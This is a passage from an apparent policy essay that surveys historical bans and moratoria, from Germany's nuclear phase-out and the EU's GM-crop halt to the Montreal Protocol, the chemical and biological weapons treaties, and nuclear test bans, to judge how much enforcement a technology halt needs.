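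German voters have been able to revisit the nuclear phase-out throughout. In 2009 they elected a government that extended the reactors' lives, and the phase-out is now being debated again. Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reported that the AfD, a far-right party, proposed a return to nuclear power in March 2026. The chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has criticised the phase-out but does not see nuclear power as an answer to the country's current energy problems.

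World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) covers a letter from retired plant managers who think the most recently closed reactors could run again. They concede that the present operators don't want to restart them under current rules, but say that only nuclear law is keeping other investors away. A report they rely on, written with a pro-nuclear group, estimates that up to 14 reactors could return and that their power would be cheap enough to need no subsidy, but no investor has had the chance to test this. Demolition crews are dismantling the plants, so each year of delay makes the ban more expensive to reverse.

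### The American gap in new reactors

The United States never banned nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, issued no permit to build a new one between 1978 and 2012. Regulation contributed to this gap, but other factors also played a large part. The gap therefore only partly supports those who cite it as evidence that ordinary regulation can stop a major industry for a generation.

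Growth in electricity demand slowed first. American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year until 1973, and utilities ordered reactors on the assumption that this growth would continue. After that year's oil shock, electricity use grew less than half as fast, and high interest rates made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that took ten years to build. Utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered from 1974 onwards.

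Licensing then added to the cost of plants that were already expensive. The NRC tightened its safety rules repeatedly during the 1970s, and again after the accident. Builders had to redesign and sometimes tear out finished work while interest on their loans accumulated. Cost and regulation are therefore hard to separate, because part of the cost came from complying with the rules. Some of those rules presumably also prevented accidents.

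A cleaner test came when the NRC started granting licences again, and most of the companies that received them chose not to build. In 2012 it approved two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. The Vogtle reactors started up in 2023 and 2024, years late and at a cost of about $35 billion, more than twice the first estimate. The owners of the Summer project gave up in 2017 after spending some $9 billion. Over the next few years several other utilities obtained licences and then shelved their plans, mostly because natural gas had become so cheap.

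France is evidence that nuclear power was not bound to fail. Its government began a huge programme in 1974, just as American utilities were starting to cancel reactors, and by 1990 nuclear power supplied 75 percent of French electricity, according to the Parlamentsdirektion. The state planned the programme, and its own utility repeatedly built the same few designs. American utilities could not easily copy this because each ordered its own plants and answered to its own state regulators.

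Some American states did halt new nuclear plants. In 1976 California barred them until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of nuclear waste permanently. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because a state may decide whether a power plant makes economic sense. No permanent disposal site has opened since, so a moratorium with a reasonable-sounding condition has worked as a ban. Wisconsin's legislature repealed a similar law in 2016.

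The nearest American equivalent of Zwentendorf is Shoreham, a finished reactor on Long Island that cost about $6 billion. The county refused to take part in plans to evacuate residents after an accident. The NRC licensed the plant anyway in 1989, but by then its owner had agreed with New York State to close it, and it never sold power commercially. Local politicians stopped it by refusing to cooperate, and electricity customers paid much of the bill.

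Overall, the American gap is a poor example of restraint. Utilities would probably have accepted a good deal of regulation if demand had kept growing at 7 percent a year.

### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s the American government was paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707. Opponents disliked the expense and the noise, and some scientists feared it would damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding, the Senate by 51 votes to 46. Boeing was still legally free to continue with private money but did not try. The House of Representatives voted to revive the project in May, but Boeing warned that restarting would cost far more, and the Senate refused.

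The legal ban came two years later, in 1973, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over American land without special permission. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a boom and which can crack plaster and windows. The rule formally covered every civil operator, but outside the Soviet Union only the buyers of Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, could break it. Airlines and pilots who did so risked fines and losing the certificates they needed to fly. Air traffic controllers were already tracking every airliner, so enforcement required almost no new effort. Either the FAA or Congress could lift the ban.

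The sceptics have a strong case here. Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines with the most important options to buy Concorde, gave them up in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued its rule. They knew the rule was coming, since the agency had proposed it in 1970. But it still allowed supersonic flight over the ocean, and British Airways and Air France flew Concorde across the Atlantic from 1976 until 2003, with only 14 of the aircraft between them. Concorde burned enormous amounts of fuel and carried about 100 passengers, and nobody built a successor even for the routes where it was legal. The ban closed the American domestic market to an aircraft that was already struggling to make money elsewhere.

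The ban may have mattered more later, by discouraging anyone from designing a quieter aircraft for routes such as New York to Los Angeles. In January 2025 the start-up Boom Supersonic flew a small test plane faster than sound over California, with special permission, and reported that no boom had reached the ground. That June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the speed limit within 180 days and to regulate noise instead. The ban had lasted half a century, and for most of that time no company had much to gain from fighting it.

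### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops or foods, although it had no law against them. Companies needed EU approval to sell a GM seed, and member states voted on each application. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The European Commission could have pushed applications through but mostly chose not to. The halt applied to a few seed and chemical companies, such as Monsanto and Syngenta, and was enforced only by leaving their applications unanswered.

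This enforcement was gentle but not very accountable. No parliament had voted for a moratorium, and there was no statute for a court to strike down. The challenge came from outside in 2003, when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members promise not to restrict food imports on health grounds without a scientific basis.

In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU, finding that a general moratorium had existed in practice and had caused undue delay, in breach of WTO rules on food safety measures. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products it examined. It faulted six member states for banning GM products the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, or whether countries may require approval before it goes on sale.

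By then the EU had passed the labelling rules and resumed approvals, starting with a type of sweetcorn in 2004. The moratorium had done what the five governments asked. The ruling hardly changed what European farmers grow. In 2015 the EU let governments forbid the cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, and more than half did. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize that the EU approved before the moratorium, and they grow it mostly in Spain.

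GM crops were economically viable. By 2004 they made up about 85 percent of American soybean acreage, and European companies had invested heavily in them. Demand for GM food was weak in Europe, where many shoppers refused to eat it and supermarkets removed it from their shelves without waiting for a law. Still, some farmers wanted to grow the crops and could not. Europe's livestock industry kept importing GM soybeans for feed throughout the moratorium, because the EU had approved them in 1996 and had few other sources of cheap protein. Restraint was weaker where it would have cost an established industry a lot of money.

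### Cloned and gene-edited babies

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, many governments moved quickly to stop anyone from cloning people. Britain already required a licence for work on human embryos. When a court decided in November 2001 that the existing law did not cover cloned embryos, Parliament passed a new act in under a fortnight, with up to ten years in prison for placing a cloned embryo in a woman. France later set a maximum sentence of 30 years. The United States has no federal ban because legislators who wanted to prohibit all cloned human embryos could not agree with those who only wanted to prevent births, though some states passed their own bans.

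Such sentences are severe, but very few people risk them, because cloning a baby takes embryologists, a clinic and women willing to supply eggs and carry the pregnancy. Nobody has shown that it has ever happened. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence.

It is unclear how much the laws did to prevent human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, many cloned animals die young, and infertile couples nearly always have better options. Scientists in China did not report the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method until 2018. For most of the period since 1997, a clinic would have struggled to clone a person even if it had been legal, and there was little demand.

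Heritable gene editing is a harder test, because it is easier to do and more people want it. It means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. Around 70 countries prohibit it. In the United States, Congress has attached a clause to the FDA's annual funding since December 2015 that stops the agency from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A clinical trial cannot legally begin without that review. The halt ends if Congress does not renew the clause each year.

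In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV needs to infect most people. The girls' father had the virus, but clinics already had a safe way to prevent a father from passing it on. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited his experiment but did not make it a crime. So in December 2019 a court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, after finding that they had forged ethics documents. The court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. A third edited child had been born by then.

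China is an authoritarian state, and the court tried He in private, but democracies also imprison people who practise medicine illegally. Despite its surveillance, the Chinese government did not stop him. The public learned of the twins only after their birth, first from a journalist who had found the clinical trial in a registry and then from He's own videos. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

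The law punished He Jiankui's breach but did not prevent it. It may still have deterred others, since no other scientist announced a gene-edited child in the years after his conviction.

Scientists who favour a pause have since called for longer ones. In 2019 a group that included Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, and Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium, proposed a halt of perhaps five years. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for ten. They argued that editing can cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells, and that any mistake could pass to later generations. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have a healthy child by testing several embryos and choosing one without it.

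By then private investors were interested. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could be made safe. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, has a similar aim. The founders say that editing could spare families from inherited disease, including couples for whom choosing among embryos does not work, and that open research is better than leaving the field to people like He Jiankui. Their critics suspect the real market is parents who want taller or cleverer children.

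Investors are paying for research whose intended product is illegal in most rich countries, so in this case companies were not going to abandon the technology anyway as a bad investment. The investors presumably expect the laws to change or know of a country that has none. A clinic abroad could serve American parents without breaking American law, and no police force inspects embryos at the border. But a company would have to advertise the procedure to find paying customers, and its doctors could then lose their licences at home or go to prison in any country where the procedure is a crime.

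## Treaties backed by trade rules, money and inspection

National laws apply only within a country's borders, so a government that wants a halt elsewhere needs other governments to agree to it. No world police force can punish a state that breaks such an agreement. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals instead relies on trade limits and money, and the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has almost no such measures. The nuclear test bans depend on instruments that can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away.

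### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. When 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, factories were making more than 1.8 million tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals a year, according to the UN Environment Programme. Every country has since joined.

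At first the members agreed only to slow production. *Twenty Questions* (2006), by NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, describes how they then tightened the schedule. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the most damaging chemicals by 2000 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones, and in 1992 they brought the rich countries' date forward to 1996. Chemical companies could make substitutes, which helped. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had supported international limits since 1986 and expected to sell the replacements.

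The obvious way to avoid the treaty's limits was to stay out of it and sell CFCs to everyone else. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, the protocol's rules on trade with non-members, blocked most of that trade. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs and ban their import from non-members. A non-member was exempt if it met the same limits as members and supplied data to prove it. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Montreal Protocol*, the rules also stopped companies from moving their factories to non-member countries and exporting back to members. A country that took in CFC factories would therefore have had few customers, unlike the tax havens in Matthew Barnett's argument.

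Poorer countries had a different reason to stay out. They had done little of the damage and were just starting to buy refrigerators. China and India joined only after the rich members agreed in 1990 to pay for the change. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts pledges from 1991 to 2025 at $5.1 billion, or about $150 million a year worldwide, which is very little for an agreement of this size. By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, including training for customs officers and repair technicians.

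The treaty gives international inspectors no right of entry. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, a committee of ten member governments looks into suspected breaches, mostly by letter, and may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists technical and financial help as the first possible response, followed by cautions and then the suspension of rights under the treaty, such as trade and funding.

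Victor (1996) studied the committee's first years in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. The committee asked 16 countries that had persistently failed to report their data to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought some figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. The threat of losing money worked faster, getting results almost immediately the one time the committee made it, against Mauritania. Victor thought the committee's own influence was limited to countries that could comply fairly easily.

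In 1995 Russia and four other former communist states told the committee that they were about to miss their targets. The members did not punish Russia. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, offered to pay for the closures if the committee approved Russia's plan. edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports that seven Russian companies eventually received $17.3 million to stop making CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. In 1998 Russia had half of the world's capacity to make these chemicals. The buyout was a bargain, but it only worked because the factories were old and their market was disappearing.

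### CFC smuggling

Russian factories were also the main source of a black market. When the United States banned new CFCs in January 1996, Americans still had about 80 million vehicles designed to use them. Smugglers could buy the gas abroad for as little as $2 a pound and sell it for up to ten times as much, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. Officials thought at least 20 million pounds, or about 9,000 tonnes, had come in illegally in 1996 alone. As an example of the trade at its smallest scale, the Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market* describes a taco stand in Tijuana that also sold one-pound cans of refrigerant, which customers could carry back across the border in a pocket.

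The larger dealers used false papers. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group whose staff pose as buyers, describes brokers who labelled new Russian gas as recycled gas, which was legal to trade, or declared that the new gas was in transit to Latin America. A German company, Taifun, imported 650 tonnes of CFCs from China over three years. CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, then cost about $2 a kilogram in China and $35 in the European Union. A Belgian customer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders, had the gas tested and told the authorities.

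American police and customs officers pursued the trade seriously. Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or were convicted. Courts imposed $40 million in fines and 76 years of prison, an average of under eight months per defendant. The manager of one shipping firm got five years, while Taifun's director received a suspended sentence. These are ordinary penalties for customs fraud, and the places officers searched were ports and warehouses.

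The smuggling shows that people still wanted CFCs, so the treaty stopped something that would otherwise have continued. It also gives a rough measure of how much evasion a halt can withstand. Americans had used around 300,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s, so even 9,000 smuggled tonnes replaced only a few percent of the old supply. That was too little to do serious damage to the ozone layer. The same rate of evasion would defeat a halt if one successful defector were enough to cause a disaster.

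Drivers could keep their air conditioning and noticed the ban mostly through their repair bills. Garages could keep using the existing stockpile, which officials expected to last two years, and converting an older car to a safer refrigerant cost up to $300.

### The CFC-11 violation

The members' worst breach came to light in 2018, when researchers announced that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Production of the chemical, once a common ingredient of insulating foam, should have ended everywhere by 2010. It still leaks from old buildings and refrigerators, but its concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year after production ended. Instead, the decline slowed from about 2013.

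They found this out without visiting a factory. Two networks, with 13 remote sites between them, measure the gas in clean air, and from the rate of decline scientists can work out how much the world is emitting. To find the source, they used stations in South Korea and Japan that catch polluted air from the mainland, and traced each plume backwards with wind records. The trail led mainly to two provinces of eastern China, Shandong and Hebei. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives emissions in thousands of tonnes a year:

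| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (China) or 2014–2018 (world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, attribute at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Nobody has identified where the rest came from, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station near enough. Montzka and colleagues estimate that secret factories made an average of between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2013 to 2018, most of it probably for foam.

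Chinese inspectors found hardly any of this. They checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found CFC-11 in the raw materials of ten, according to *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) in the state newspaper China Daily. They also destroyed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas. An industry association insisted that significant use of CFC-11 in China was impossible. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency told the Cooling Post, a trade publication, that the three sites China had located by then were far too small to explain the emissions.

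But the emissions fell before the pandemic closed factories. Montzka and colleagues think the likely cause was tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere. Some producers may have stopped early, since related chemicals in the air suggest production in eastern China was already declining in 2017 and 2018. One foam maker who did not stop went to prison for ten months. China Daily reported that his company was fined 700,000 yuan, about $100,000, and forfeited twice that in profits. The treaty's other members imposed no penalty on China.

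This was a good result for such mild enforcement. If the reductions last, the damage to the ozone layer should be small. Still, the violation went on for about five years before anyone reported it. The country's government watches its citizens closely, but it was foreign scientists measuring air who found the factories.

The treaty's members have been slow to fill the gaps in that monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat reported that at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. They were also still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for. They gave the fund $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier budgets, although UNEP had presented estimates starting at $1.2 billion. Members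 may feel less urgency because the world has, by the secretariat's count, eliminated 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

The protocol is therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that every halt needs authoritarian enforcement. It is weaker evidence about technologies that promise military or economic dominance, because a country that gave up the convenience of CFCs lost some money but did not become less powerful.

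### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Weapons are a harder test because the likely violator is the government itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using poison gas. It opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, and 193 states have joined. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists the convention among its models for limiting AI compute.

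Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its chemical weapons, the factories that made them and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors. They watched continuously while members destroyed their weapons, and before the pandemic they also visited about 240 civilian plants a year. The host government gets a few days' notice, and the inspectors may look around the plant, read its records and take samples to check that the plant makes what its owner declared.

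A hidden weapons factory would not be on the list, so the convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse, but it can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter. The OPCW's governing council can stop a request if three-quarters of its members consider it frivolous.

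On paper, this is one of the most intrusive powers governments have ever accepted. No member used it in the treaty's first 25 years, even though members publicly accused one another of cheating. A government that requests an inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and it may face a retaliatory request. The United States also weakened the procedure with its 1998 implementing law, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples to laboratories abroad. Other countries then had little reason to be more open.

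American law also protects companies by requiring officials to get a warrant if a firm refuses to let inspectors in. Inspections burden a few thousand plants around the world and don't directly affect most people.

One private citizen did go to prison because of the treaty. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a former friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law, and a judge sentenced her to six years. In 2014 all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn the conviction, most of them because Congress had not clearly meant to make a local assault a chemical weapons crime.

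### Destroying the declared chemical stockpiles

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly all of it Russian or American. Russia and the United States both missed the original 2007 deadline and the 2012 limit on extensions. Interfax's *Russia Fails to Complete 2000 Chemical Weapons Destruction Plan* describes how Russia was supposed to destroy its first 400 tonnes by May 2000 but had no plant ready and too little money to build one. As with CFCs, other countries helped to pay, and Russia finished in 2017. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared weapons in Kentucky in July 2023. The members never punished either country for the delays, because both were clearly trying and inspectors could see the stockpiles shrinking.

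These countries may not have given up much. Gas was terrible in the First World War, but modern troops have masks and protective suits, and Russia and the United States both kept nuclear weapons. Generals had little desire to keep ageing shells that leaked. The convention did get rid of weapons that states had spent decades and large sums accumulating, but it is weak evidence that a treaty could do the same for weapons that states think they need.

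Syria, however, did think it needed chemical weapons. It had still not joined the convention in August 2013, when a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal between Washington and Moscow, Syria joined and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had removed all of the declared stockpile by June 2014. Light enforcement was not enough to achieve even that much disarmament, which took a threat to bomb one government.

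The disarmament was also incomplete. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and attacked again with Britain and France in 2018. Neither attack had UN authorisation. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote, a penalty they had never used before and that Bashar al-Assad could easily tolerate. No Syrian government offered inspectors real cooperation until after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. By then the OPCW suspected that the programme had involved more than 100 sites, about four times as many as Assad had declared.

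Russia's own violations were smaller in scale. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter collapsed in the English city of Salisbury from Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that Russia had never declared. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a discarded bottle of the nerve agent. Novichok also poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Siberia in 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. Western countries expelled about 150 Russian officials after Salisbury and later imposed sanctions, and in 2023 Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's council.

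The convention's designers wanted to make it hard to prepare for chemical warfare without being noticed. Such warfare requires tonnes of agent, large plants and trained troops. They did not expect to find every laboratory able to make the few grams of nerve agent needed for an assassination, which no plausible number of inspections would achieve.

### Biopreparat and the ban on biological weapons

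The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Governments signed it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Members promise not to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The treaty's negotiators accepted this for reasons that seemed sensible at the time. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, without waiting for a treaty, because his advisers thought germ weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones. Inspection also looked close to impossible, because the same tanks can grow vaccine strains or anthrax, and a government can destroy its stocks and regrow them within weeks.

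The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then began a larger weapons programme than the one it had before. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made medicines. Its deputy director, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that it had more than 30,000 employees. Biopreparat's scientists worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox, and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains. Many of its junior staff believed the Americans were secretly doing the same.

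One clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat, and the KGB, the secret police, confiscated hospital records. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

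President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon ended, and outsiders never entered the Russian military's laboratories. The Soviet government suffered no formal penalty for the worst known violation of any arms control treaty.

The violator here was an authoritarian government. Its control over the press and travel allowed it to hide tens of thousands of weapons workers. A journalist could not have published a story about Sverdlovsk, and the victims' families could not sue. This case counts against the argument that a dependable halt needs states with more power over their citizens, because this state used that power to cheat.

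Democracies have also tested the limits of the convention. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a small germ plant from commercial parts, to see how easily terrorists could do it, and were planning to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials described the work as defensive, but some arms control lawyers thought it came close to a violation. These projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, and reporters were able to uncover and publicize them.

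A ban without enforcement failed completely against the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapon. But nobody had tried moderate enforcement on the Soviet Union, so we cannot tell from its cheating whether that would have failed too. A defender of the strategic claim therefore cannot use this case to show that only very harsh measures would have worked.

Iraq gives some idea of how hard the job would have been. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had wider access there than any treaty allows, backed by sanctions and the threat of more bombing. Iraq still denied having had an offensive germ weapons programme until 1995. The inspectors uncovered the programme partly by going through suppliers' invoices, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the broth used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Inspection succeeded, but it took four years in a defeated country,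 and inspectors could not have relied on the threat of bombing against a nuclear-armed superpower.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The drug industry had lobbied against the system. Without inspectors, the treaty has hardly affected private companies or citizens, except through the criminal laws members passed against making biological weapons.

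### Nuclear test bans

Nuclear explosions are much harder to hide than germs. In the 1950s, American and Soviet open-air tests scattered radioactive dust around the world, and scientists found some of it in children's teeth. Both governments wanted to be seen to stop but distrusted each other. They disagreed mainly over underground tests, which scientists could not always distinguish from earthquakes with the seismometers of the day. President Kennedy wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suspected that inspections would be used for spying and offered no more than three.

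The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over inspections by leaving underground nuclear tests out of the treaty they signed in August 1963. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests with its own aircraft, satellites and instruments, without on-site inspections. None of the three countries has tested in the atmosphere since.

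The treaty stopped its members from carrying out the tests that exposed voters to fallout, but it did not restrain the arms race. Testing continued underground, where the United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the open air until 1974 and China until 1980. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area. France announced the next year that it would move its tests underground.

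The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions everywhere. It has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several have not. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. China has signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Its monitoring system works anyway. About nine-tenths of the 337 stations and laboratories planned around the world are running. Seismometers detect vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and other sensors record very low sounds in the air. Some stations also filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, under a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Seismic stations on several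 continents detected it at once, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada caught traces of radioactive xenon that had drifted across the Pacific.

If the treaty were in force, inspectors could also search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspected test, with the approval of 30 of the 51 members of its council. For now, they can inspect a site only if invited. Private citizens have nothing to comply with, since only governments have nuclear weapons to test.

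From June 1998 to the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion. The UN Security Council punished it with sanctions as part of the wider effort to stop states from getting nuclear weapons. The other nuclear states stopped testing under voluntary moratoria, with no treaty in force and no inspectors.

Stopping nuclear tests was easier for the United States than for China. After a thousand tests, the United States had enough data to check its weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, so the halt helped preserve its lead. China had done only 45 when it stopped in 1996. More tests would have helped it design smaller and better warheads, and it had the money and the test site to continue. Its restraint is the best evidence among these treaties against the strategic claim, although it hurried through several tests just before stopping and may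 have felt it had tested enough.

The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton. It often detects smaller ones, but a government could still hide a much smaller test, particularly in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. American officials have accused both Russia and China of very small tests, which both deny, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without visiting the sites.

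In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Seismometers would detect a full-scale test by any country within minutes, but a government willing to endure the protests and sanctions could keep testing.

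## Pressure and force against states seeking nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and a tenth, South Africa, built six bombs and then dismantled them. Vermeer counts dozens of other countries that could make or acquire nuclear weapons but have not.

Fewer states have built nuclear weapons than Kennedy forecast, which may be partly because he was too pessimistic. About thirty governments looked into building a bomb, and many of them stopped early for their own reasons. But several wanted one very badly, and other governments used inspections, export controls, promises of protection, sanctions, sabotage and air strikes to stop them. This makes nuclear weapons the hardest case for the claim that a technology can be halted without much pressure or force.

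### The treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). In return, they may have civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The five were slow to do so, and the number of warheads worldwide rose from fewer than 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. It has since fallen to around 12,000.

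Most countries accepted this unequal bargain partly because each was safer if its neighbours accepted it too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

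The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members keep their promise. A government without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material, and inspectors then count it, weigh it, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium, before anyone could turn it into a weapon. Inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and laboratories, so most people never meet one.

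The agency can't punish anybody. If its board finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear states can veto a response. A member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice.

For two decades inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s to run a secret weapons programme alongside the nuclear programme it showed inspectors. In 1997 the IAEA therefore drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors ask for access to undeclared places and test dust for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

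### Controls on equipment

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making that material is the hardest part of building one. Enrichment plants usually spin uranium gas in thousands of fast centrifuges to concentrate the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant need specialized parts that few companies make, so this equipment is a chokepoint.

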